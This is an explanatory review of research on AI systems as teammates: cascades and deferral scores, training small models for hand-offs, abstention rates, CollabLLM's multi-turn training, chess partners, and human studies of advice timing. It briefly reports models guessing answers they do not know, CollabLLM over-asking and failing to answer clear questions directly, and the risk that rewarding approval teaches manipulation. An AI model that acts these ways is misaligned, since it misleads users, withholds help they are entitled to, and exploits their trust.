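The obvious method is to multiply the token probabilities, which gives the probability of the whole text but penalizes long answers. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of 10 tokens scores 60% and one of 100 tokens scores 0.6%, so the system hands over long answers whether or not they are good. Length says something about quality, since the longest answers in one translation test often repeated themselves, but the product gives it too much weight. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes the direct effect of length, but in the same test this overcorrected, and the system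 handed over too many short answers.

Both methods can also hide one doubtful word among many safe ones. Suppose a user asks who designed a building, and the model writes 20 tokens, giving 19 of them a probability of 99% and the architect's name only 20%. The geometric mean is 91%, so this answer scores higher than one in which every token has a probability of 90%. The product ranks the two answers in the same order. Both methods can also score an answer too low when it can be worded in many ways, because a model may give a high probability to the meaning but a low probability to each wording.

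Gupta and colleagues tried scores based on quantiles of the token probabilities, such as the lowest one. The lowest probability was good at detecting repetition and garbled characters, but no single quantile worked best on every task. They therefore trained a small network to combine several quantiles into a deferral rule. They tested the scores on a cascade of two FLAN-T5 models, which are small by current standards. The table shows how much each score improved the cascade over handing over queries at random, averaged over all hand-over rates:

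| Task | Product | Average | Lowest token | Learned rule | Learned rule with internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +10.4% | +12.2% |
| Trivia questions | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +15.5% | +19.6% |
| French to English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +3.0% | +2.9% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | +5.2% | +5.0% |

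On the first two tasks, the product was worse than choosing at random. The learned rule was the most consistent, though not always the best. The last column adds information from inside both networks, including an early layer of the larger one. This helped most on tasks with short answers, but it requires running part of the larger model on every query.

### Training on what either model can predict

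The methods so far leave the small model unchanged. Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, trained it further for its place in the cascade. Ordinary training of a language model applies log-loss to every token of the correct answer. Their loss gives each token a weight:

$$-\sum_i w_i\,\log p_S(y_i)\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if either model's top prediction for token } i \text{ is right}\\ 0 & \text{if both are wrong}\end{cases}$$

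Here $p_S(y_i)$ is the small model's probability for the correct token, given the query and the tokens before it. Suppose a text contains a rare surname that neither model can predict. Ordinary log-loss puts a large penalty on the surname, and training uses some of the small model's capacity on it. The cascade-aware loss skips the surname and keeps the rest of the sentence. The large model stays fixed, and developers need only its predictions on the training data.

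Wang and colleagues tested the method with two of Google's PaLM 2 models on more than 60 language tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the cascade was two percentage points more accurate than one that used an ordinarily trained small model and the same amount of computation. The amount of computation saved at a fixed accuracy is less clear, because the paper reports 13% in one place and 50%, with 13% fewer queries handed over, in another.

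The comparison with distillation tests more directly whether the most accurate model is the best teammate. In distillation, the small model learns to match the large model's probabilities as well as the correct answers. This made the small model better on its own than ordinary training did, while cascade-aware training left its standalone accuracy on SuperGLUE roughly unchanged. But the cascade with the cascade-aware model performed better, especially when it could make only a few calls to the large model.

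Wang and colleagues also split the cascade's accuracy into the part from queries the small model kept and the part from queries it handed over. The second part was about the same with either form of training, so the whole gain came from better answers to the queries the small model kept.

Some of that gain requires no sacrifice elsewhere, since on translation the cascade-aware model was better even when it answered every query itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the skipped tokens include errors in the training data, which would harm any model. The small model improved on some individual tasks and got worse on others. The researchers expected this, because the loss skips more tokens on harder tasks.

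The loss also only partly follows the logic of the cascade. If the large model can answer a query and the small one can't, the system should hand it over, so the small model doesn't need to learn it. Mozannar and Sontag's most successful variant for limited models applied this idea by skipping the cases that the expert gets right. Wang and colleagues instead keep the tokens that the large model predicts correctly, treating its success as a sign that a token can be learned. A version that used only the large model's predictions to choose tokens did nearly as well as the full method, while keeping only the tokens that the small model already predicted correctly made training very slow. These results may be partly because a cascade hands over whole answers, so the answer to a query that the small model should keep can still contain tokens it hasn't learned.

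They also compared ways of turning token probabilities into a hand-over score. The simple average worked best, unlike in Gupta and colleagues' tests, so developers probably have to choose a score for their own models and tasks.

### Making a model unsure of its own errors

Cascade-aware training ignores the hardest tokens but doesn't stop the small model from being confident about them. Rabanser and colleagues' loss, called Gatekeeper, does. It starts from a small model that developers have already trained for the task and treats its right and wrong answers differently:

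$$\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{right}}-\log p_y\;+\;(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$$

When the model's top answer is right, Gatekeeper uses ordinary log-loss, which pushes the model's confidence up. When the top answer is wrong, the loss measures how far the model's probabilities $p$ are from $U$, which gives every option the same probability. On a question with four options, a wrong answer at 97% confidence has a loss of about 1.22, one at 70% has 0.45, and a model that gives each option 25% has zero. Gatekeeper therefore lowers the model's confidence on questions it gets wrong, rather than training it toward the right answer as ordinary training would, and the low confidence sends the query to the large model.

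As the model changes, training re-sorts its predictions into right and wrong. For text, training applies the same loss function to each token. The cascade then measures confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities are, on average, across the answer's tokens.

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At high values, the small model kept or slightly improved its accuracy but became only slightly better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. At low values, it separated them much better but lost accuracy overall. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as the model "unlearning" part of the task and concentrating on easier cases.

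They score a cascade by the share of the possible improvement over random hand-overs that it achieves. Suppose the small model is right on 70% of queries and the large one on 90%, and the system hands over 30%. Choosing those queries at random would give 76% accuracy and choosing them perfectly would give 90%, so a cascade that reaches 83% scores 0.5. The reported score combines all hand-over rates. For a cascade of two Google Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, they report gains of 7 times the untuned model's score on easy science questions and 10 times on hard ones. On two sets of photographs, the gains were 0.72 and 2 times the untuned score. Prompting the small Gemma model to lower its confidence or answer "N" when unsure did not reliably help.

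These gains don't show how much the team improved, because the measure compares each cascade with random hand-overs by the same small model. If that model becomes less accurate, the comparison gets easier to beat. With $p_S$ and $p_L$ for the two models' accuracies and $s$ for the score, the cascade's accuracy averaged over all hand-over rates works out as

$$\frac{p_S+p_L}{2}+\frac{s\,p_S\,(p_L-p_S)}{2}$$

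If the small model is 70% accurate and the large one 90%, a score of 0.4 gives the cascade an average accuracy of 82.8% across hand-over rates. If training lowers the small model's accuracy to 60%, the score has to reach 0.87 to match that. The average includes low hand-over rates, where the small model's own accuracy matters most, so a cascade that hands over many queries could still benefit from a smaller gain in the score. Rabanser and colleagues plot the whole cascade's accuracy at fixed hand-over rates in an appendix, but they comment only on the small model's accuracy, which generally fell as $\alpha$ approached zero. They also acknowledge that they compared Gatekeeper mainly with one untuned baseline. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the whole cascade's accuracy because they measured it at the same computing budget.

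The more recent *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) examines whether Gatekeeper's calibration still works on corrupted inputs. It calls this an open question because earlier work on cascades mostly used clean data that resembled the training data. If the small model misread a blurred photograph with high confidence, it would never pass the photograph to the large model.

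### Do current models recognise what they don't know?

A language model can also signal that it needs help by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. The test's "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model guessed instead of declining.

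The rates vary widely between models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and a partner gives the right answer to every question they decline.

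| | Guesses 59% of the time | Guesses 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong guesses | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Questions handed over | 16.4 | 38.4 |
| Share of its own answers that are right | 72% | 97% |
| Team total | 76.4 | 98.4 |

The two models have the same standalone accuracy, but the one that rarely guesses gives the team 22 more right answers. It also hands over more than twice as many questions, so the other model could still be better for the team if the partner's time is valuable enough.

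A low rate does not indicate how much a model knows. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The rate also does not fall steadily as models improve. Of the two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher on the firm's general index, with 59 points to Argon's 50, but it guessed more often.

The best models have nevertheless improved on the test as a whole. Artificial Analysis introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The test's net score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on this scale, which runs from −100 to 100.

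A model that rarely declines to answer may still give lower probabilities to its guesses, and a cascade could use these to decide which queries to hand over if developers have access to them. But Gupta and colleagues point to evidence that training on human feedback, a usual step in building a chatbot, makes a model's probabilities less well calibrated, so developers can't assume that guesses will get lower ones.

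### When the partner is a person

Cascade-aware training needs the partner's prediction for every token in the training data. A larger model can easily supply millions of these, but a person can't, so developers would have to use a human partner's judgements of whole answers, and would have far fewer of them. If the person gets a case right because she knows the customer or the patient, a model without that knowledge may still be unable to learn it, and training on it could waste capacity.

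Gatekeeper is easier to transfer because it can use the correct answers alone and needs no data about the partner, but this also means it can't adapt to the partner's strengths. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes, so handing over never turns a right answer into a wrong one. But people make mistakes that a model would avoid. If a person is weak on the queries the model is unsure about, as in the dog-specialist tests, the system needs a deferral rule trained on that person's answers.

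The penalty for a hand-over is also harder to set in advance when the query goes to a person. A larger model has a price per token, but a person has limited hours, and a query may have to wait until she is free. The system may need a different threshold for handing over queries on a busy day.

Finally, a larger model with fixed parameters answers a query the same way no matter how often the small model has been wrong before. A person who receives only the query may work much as she would alone. But if the system also shows her the small model's draft, her answer may depend on how much she trusts the small model, and developers again need to model when she accepts advice.

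## Can an assistant be trained on the outcome of a whole conversation?

People rarely tell a language model everything they want in their first message, so the value of its first reply depends partly on how it affects the rest of the conversation. Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely, but they usually score each reply by itself. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that scoring replies this way leads models to answer immediately when asking a question would help more.

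### A question that loses on the first turn

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report without saying whether the summary is for experts or the public, and both are equally likely. The right summary is worth 1 to her, minus 0.2 for each draft she reads, 0.1 for each correction she writes, and 0.1 for each short question she answers. A judge who sees only the first reply scores a full draft at 0.8 and a question at 0.3.

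| First reply | Judge's score | Value to her if the model's guess is right | Value if it is wrong | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Question | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The draft scores higher on the first turn, but the question is better over the whole conversation because it prevents a wrong draft and a correction. Adding up the scores of separate replies makes the problem worse, because a wrong draft followed by a right one totals 1.6, while a question followed by a right draft totals only 1.1.

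Asking is worthwhile only if the model would guess wrong more than a third of the time, because asking carries a penalty of 0.1 and avoids a penalty of 0.3 when the guess would have been wrong. The user must also know the answer. If experts and the public are equally likely, she has to be able to answer more than two thirds of the time.

### How CollabLLM works

CollabLLM scores a reply by how the conversation might continue. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. Its instructions include the goal, such as the finished article the user wants, and tell it to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and end the chat once it has what it needs. For each candidate reply, the simulation samples three continuations of up to two more turns. The reply's reward is the average, over the three, of

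$$R=\text{task score}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)+\text{interactivity}$$

The task score measures the final document, program or answer. The tokens are the text the user has to read and write. A language model acting as judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The first two terms resemble team utility, since they subtract human effort from the value of the result. For coding and maths, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so 200 tokens lower the reward by 0.1, and text beyond 2,000 tokens doesn't lower it any further.

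Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards:

1. A larger model, GPT-4o, writes several replies to the simulated user's message.
2. The simulation computes each reply's reward and marks the best as "chosen" and a lower-ranked one as "rejected".
3. The chosen reply and the user's simulated response join the conversation, and the process repeats until it ends. This produced 500 training conversations per task.
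4. The small model learns to imitate the chosen replies, or to make them more likely than the rejected ones. The second method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
5. In a further "online" stage, the small model writes the candidate replies itself, so the rewards apply to its own behaviour.

In one coding example of the reward's effect, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote code that also deleted punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the multi-turn reward was much higher for the question. CollabLLM's final program passed every test, while the untrained model's program was still wrong after the user's correction.

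### Simulated tasks and a user study

The table compares the untrained model, the same model with instructions to be proactive, and the version of CollabLLM trained with online DPO. All three worked with simulated users.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Told to be proactive | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
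| Maths: right answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, coding | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is an average of relative improvements over the best baseline. The absolute gains are two to four points. The maths task has 200 problems, so four points means eight more correct answers. Interactivity rose much more, but training had rewarded it directly, and the judge was instructed to give top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions.

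Looking ahead seemed to matter. On the document task, models trained on immediate rewards did worse than models trained with simulated continuations, even when the immediate reward had the same components.

CollabLLM also asked more clarifying questions on a question-answering test that was not part of its training. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it failed to answer 28% of clear questions directly, up from 10%.

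In the user study, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. They rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, or about three minutes of a typical half-hour session. People also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the model told to be proactive, which often asked unnecessary questions. With CollabLLM, 57% of people rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39% with the untrained model. Some users complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

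The paper reports no significance tests for these differences. The study also didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards, so it can't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of extra training on writing tasks.

### Learning what to ask

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) isolated the value of good questions more cleanly. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and turned the rest into a short request for an image. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in the final description.

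Training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 28% to 78% when it could ask one question per detail. When it couldn't ask anything, the share stayed at about 14%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. When the trained assistant could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to reproduce target images over 456 sessions and could stop answering whenever they liked. The trained model produced significantly closer matches than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. Participants could see the target image, so they could answer almost any question about it. Someone with only a vague idea of what she wants might benefit less.

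*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that asking users more questions does not always improve results. Its assistant drafts a reply, predicts how the user will respond and revises the draft before showing it. The reward is the final task score minus a small penalty for conversation length. With simulated users, the assistant solved 79.6% of maths problems, compared with 74.1% for a model trained on the same reward without the prediction step. After training, questions made up a third of its actions on writing tasks but almost none on maths and coding, where the request already contains most of what the assistant needs. Adding a training bonus that kept questions frequent lowered the score on all three kinds of task.

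### Chess partners for weaker players

In these experiments, a trained assistant may do better because it fits its user or because it is more capable. In chess, researchers can measure the two separately. An engine's standalone strength is its score against other engines, and its value as a teammate is its team's score against another team with the same weak player.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used Leela, an open-source chess engine that plays far above human level, and Maia, a program that imitates human players. The version of Maia they used played at about the level of the 20th percentile of players on an online chess site. In the "tag team" game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners can't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak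 one chooses the move.

They built three strong partners:

- Tree searches ahead using only Maia's own judgement of moves and positions.
- Expector simulates who might play the next two moves in the tag-team game and chooses the move with the best expected chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
- Attuned is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

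Each played with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The scores count a draw as half a win:

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Tree almost never beats Leela, but it is the better teammate in both games. The last row rules out the explanation that Maia simply plays better with a weak or similar partner.

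In the tag-team games, Expector's moves lowered its team's winning chances by an average of 0.21 percentage points more than Leela's moves lowered the other team's. But the Maia paired with Expector lost 0.84 points less per move than the Maia paired with Leela.

Part of this gap came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, which has no equivalent when a person and an assistant work together. A version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%. One that only helped its own partner still beat Leela's team, but by a smaller margin, scoring 57.0%.

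The fit depended on having the right model of the partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a conventional engine weakened to a similar strength, Expector and Attuned both fell to 44%. With imitations of 23 individual players, Expector's median score was 53.3%. The researchers did not test any of the assistants with human players.

### How simulated users differ from people

An assistant trained on simulated conversations faces the same risk if people behave differently from the simulated user. For example, a simulated user with the finished article in its instructions can always answer a question about it, which makes asking questions look more useful than it may be with real people.

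In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same AI agent. The people were terser and less polite. Of their messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o. Simulated users also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found polite phrases in 39% of simulated users' messages and 20% of real users'. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap between real and simulated behavior.

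This gap can remove the benefit of training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small model with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same language model after further training on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

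People preferred the assistant trained with the realistic user to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons, but preferred the one trained with the role-player in only 50.6%, no better than chance. Training with the role-player had looked successful because the assistant's score with the role-player rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Using a larger model as the role-player did not significantly improve the assistant on a benchmark of real users' requests, but using a larger model trained on real messages did.

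CollabLLM was also trained with a simulated user, and people rated it more highly, so this kind of training can work. The two studies used different models, rewards and training tasks. But a higher score with a simulated user is weak evidence that people will benefit, and it is the only evidence so far for Zeng and colleagues' method.

Training the simulated user on real messages does not fully solve the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, one model trained this way resembled real customers less than the best general-purpose models did, probably because it had trouble following the complex task instructions.

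*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated users on real chat logs to both answer and rate each of the assistant's replies. Overall, their ratings matched real people's better than the ratings of models that were only told to play a user. Using the simulated users' ratings as the reward took less than half the training computation of using a separate judge, but the assistant was only slightly better than one trained with a model told to play a user. Rewarding approval might also teach a model to manipulate its users, which a later section discusses.

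Records of real collaboration would avoid the problem of simulation, but they are scarce. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) uses records of people working alongside AI agents on websites. Its training set has only 1,247 steps, and its models are trained to predict when a person will intervene, not to improve the final result.

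## How large are the gains when real people use team-trained models?

Mahmood and colleagues tested whether a less accurate model can make a better teammate for real people. One group worked with a standard image classifier and got 68% of the images right. Another group got 75% right with a classifier trained using confidence weights, which give more weight to images that people are less sure about.

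### The experiment with 130 people

The experiment used the WoofNette photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. Mahmood and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two models. After they excluded inattentive participants, 130 people remained, each of whom had classified 18 images. Participants who got more than 70% right earned an extra five cents per correct answer.

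The researchers stopped training both models at about 65% accuracy, roughly the human level, so that people could still contribute. The table shows the results on the images used in the experiment.

| Images | People alone | Standard model alone | Team-trained model alone | People with standard model | People with team-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
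| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The figures for people alone are only a rough baseline, because they come from a separate pilot study with different images.

The team-trained model behaves much like model B in the earlier example with 100 cases. It is 23 points worse than the standard model on objects, but people seem to have ignored those errors. It is ten points better on dogs, and people were nine points more accurate on dogs with it.

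The results are less impressive when compared with the AI alone. People with the standard model did five points worse than that model would have done alone. People with the team-trained model did eight points better than their model alone, but only two points better than the standard model alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the seven-point gain therefore makes up for how poorly people used the standard model.

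Mahmood and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the overall gain, but they don't state whether their t-test compared 130 personal averages or 2,340 separate answers. This matters because one person's answers aren't independent. Someone who knows dog breeds, for example, will get many of the dogs right. If all the answers were independent and the groups were equal in size, the standard error of the seven-point gain would be about 1.9 points. If people's underlying accuracy varied with a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error would be about 2.6 points. The gain would still be significant, but its plausible range would be about 2 to 12 points.

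The rise from 82% to 86% on objects is marked as significant at the 0.001 level in the paper's table but described as insignificant in the text. The text is almost certainly right. With about 570 answers per group, the standard error of the difference is at least 2.2 points, so a four-point gain falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

The direction of this difference is odd, since the standard model was far better on objects. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that some object images are hard and that the team-trained model helped with those. But accuracy was also four points higher on the half of the images where they expected people to be most confident. The second group may have included better classifiers, in which case the gain on dogs is somewhat inflated too. Testing each person without advice first would have shown whether it did.

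The gain is also much larger than in simulations of the same task. In Amin and colleagues' simulations on WoofNette, a model trained with similar weights raised team accuracy by only 0.8 points over the standard model, and their single team-trained model raised it by 1.8 points. The experiment used different models, and its participants behaved differently from the simulated people, so the figures needn't match. Still, either chance inflated the gain in the experiment or real people are better at ignoring bad advice than the simulated ones.

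### Choosing when to show advice

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and optimise when people see its advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried this with 1,096 online workers. Each worker estimated how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of pretrial release. After the worker gave an initial estimate, a learned policy determined whether to show an algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained the policy to recognise when the algorithm was closer to the truth than the person, using 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment.

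They compared the policy with four other arrangements. The linear score in the table is one minus the error, and the quadratic score is one minus the squared error.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.653 |
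| Algorithm alone | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The learned policy beat constant advice on both scores. Showing advice at random times didn't, so showing less advice does not help by itself. The policy chose correctly 74% of the time. A policy with perfect knowledge would have gained far more.

Noti and Chen conclude that people with the learned policy performed about as well as the algorithm, because they did better on the linear score and worse on the quadratic one. The linear result is weak support, because that score rewards extreme forecasts. In the experiment's data, 32.6% of defendants broke their terms, so forecasting 0% for everybody would give a linear score of about 0.67, higher than any group in the table. The quadratic score, on which the algorithm alone did better, is proper, so it doesn't reward exaggeration. But forecasting 30% for every defendant would give a quadratic score of about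 0.78, the same as people with the learned policy.

The policy also changed which mistakes people made. When Noti and Chen counted every estimate above 30% as "high risk", people with the learned policy wrongly labelled 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, up from 42%. Per 100 defendants, that is about ten fewer false alarms and three more misses, which is an improvement only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

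In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) let a policy choose both the kind of help and its timing. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional client. The system could show nothing, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation. The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received these kinds of help largely at random. An algorithm then used the data to work out which kind led to the most correct answers in each of 64 situations. This is called offline reinforcement learning because the system learns from stored data instead of experimenting on its users.

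In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policy trained for accuracy beat the usual practice of always showing a recommendation and an explanation. It beat the AI alone less consistently. Buçinca and colleagues had divided people by how much they like effortful thinking. In the first experiment, those who like it were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI. In the second, the other half beat the AI instead, with 77% against 73%.

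The policy also had access to whether the AI's recommendation was right, which no real system has, and it learned to withhold help mostly when the AI was wrong. If people had followed every correct recommendation and otherwise matched the 59% accuracy that the first experiment's more reflective participants reached unaided, they would have answered about 88% of the questions correctly. They actually reached 75%, so even perfect information about the AI's errors produced only a modest gain over the AI alone.

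Buçinca and colleagues trained another policy to improve how well people did later without help. In the first experiment, this policy helped the less reflective participants more than the accuracy policy did, but not significantly more than constant recommendations did. In the larger experiment, the policies did not differ significantly for either group.

### Choosing which cases people handle

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested deferral with 196 people. An AI sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes. A second network, trained on answers from an earlier group of people, predicted whether a person would classify each photograph correctly. The system gave the person the photographs they seemed more likely than the AI to get right.

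People correctly classified 84.5% of the photographs the system handed them, while the AI would have got 60% of them right. A control group that classified randomly chosen photographs got 67% right. The system picked photographs that suit people, so the higher score doesn't mean that deferral made anyone better at the task. Hemmer and colleagues calculate that the whole team was 80.0% accurate, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone.

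These figures imply that the system handed over about 17% of the photographs, or roughly 41 of the 240 in the test set, so the result depends on a small number of photographs handed over by one trained system. The experiment also didn't test a system that hands over the photographs the AI is least sure of, so the benefit of predicting people's strengths remains unknown.

The study does support an assumption behind many simulations of deferral, that people judge a case the same way whether or not an AI handed it to them. Hemmer and colleagues told one group that an AI had selected their photographs and told another group nothing. The first group was right on 84.5% of the photographs and the second on 83.7%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups were more satisfied than the control group, at about 3.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.35.

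Letting people choose what to delegate works less well. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* describes experiments on images in which people improved by delegating to the AI, but the combination still did not beat the AI alone. Results were best when the AI delegated the images it was uncertain about. People delegated the wrong images even when they tried hard, because they misjudged which ones were difficult.

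### Do people behave as the acceptance models assume?

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams that each had two AI agents. The agents had no training for teamwork, but the matches show how experienced players use AI advice. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final decision. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Choosing the correct agent whenever at least one was right would have scored 78%. The question writers had targeted the different weaknesses of people and AI, which left more room than usual for such gains.

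The players' behaviour partly fits Mahmood and colleagues' assumption that people take advice when they are unsure. Players who had no answer or weren't confident adopted an agent's answer 96% of the time. The simplest acceptance model also requires confident people to ignore advice. Highly confident players did overrule both agents more often, but they kept their own answer only 38% of the time.

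Bansal and colleagues' assumption that people accept or reject an AI's advice based on its stated confidence holds up less well. An observer coded the reasons players gave when they revised an answer. Players cited agreement between agents for 55% of these decisions, their own knowledge for 35%, and confidence scores for 2%. Those who relied on the scores were right only 52% of the time. A model of how people with several advisers accept advice would need to include agreement, but agreement can also mislead. When one agent confirmed a wrong answer, players failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

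Players could also mute an agent to stop it from answering other questions on its own. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. People can judge roughly whether an agent is helping and still be poor at deciding when to let it act.

We can use Mahmood and colleagues' results to roughly check another assumption, Amin and colleagues' rule that people trust an AI less when it contradicts their confident judgements. The team-trained model was wrong on many more objects than the standard model, so under this rule people should have relied on it less for dogs. Compared with the pilot baseline, people with the standard model closed 9 of the 15 points between their own accuracy on dogs and the model's. People with the team-trained model closed 18 of 25, a slightly larger share. These estimates are noisy, but they show no sign of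 the predicted loss of trust.

Acceptance also depends on how often people receive advice. Among Noti and Chen's participants who saw advice at random times, those who happened to get less of it followed it more closely. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this question, in which 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions, and the instructions presented this as deliberate. On the last two decisions, when everyone got advice, people who rated themselves as financially skilled accepted 53% of it if the AI had withheld advice earlier and 38% if it had not. Everyone else accepted 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

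Part of the effect on the self-rated experts may come from the comparison group. When the first group got no advice, the AI still recommended an alternative to the comparison group, even if their own choice was already good, and they may have grown tired of being contradicted. Under either explanation, an acceptance model fitted while people receive constant advice could be wrong for an adviser that withholds some of it. For experts, the model might underestimate acceptance, which would lead a system such as TeamRules to withhold too much advice.

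Advice can also change people's own judgement, which most team losses treat as fixed. In Noti and Chen's experiment, unaided people gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and these were more accurate than their predictions were on average. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who constantly saw its advice almost stopped predicting it, even in the estimates they made before seeing the advice. People with the learned policy continued to predict zero. Constant advice can therefore remove some of the independent knowledge that makes a person useful to the team.

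### Retraining compared with timing

The table compares these experiments with the simulations from earlier sections. A point is one percentage point of accuracy or 0.01 on a score. A dash marks comparisons that do not answer the last question.

| Study | People | What the researchers optimised | Compared with | Gain | Did the team beat the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | 130 real | Model | Standard model | 7 points | Yes, by 8 points, and the standard model by 2 |
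| Yu and colleagues | 400 real | Game-playing agent | Four other agents | Significant | – |
| Wu and colleagues (CollabLLM) | 201 real | Model | Untrained model | 17.6% higher satisfaction | – |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 50 real per task (UK test) | Displayed confidence | Original confidence | 1.7 and 8.5 points | – |
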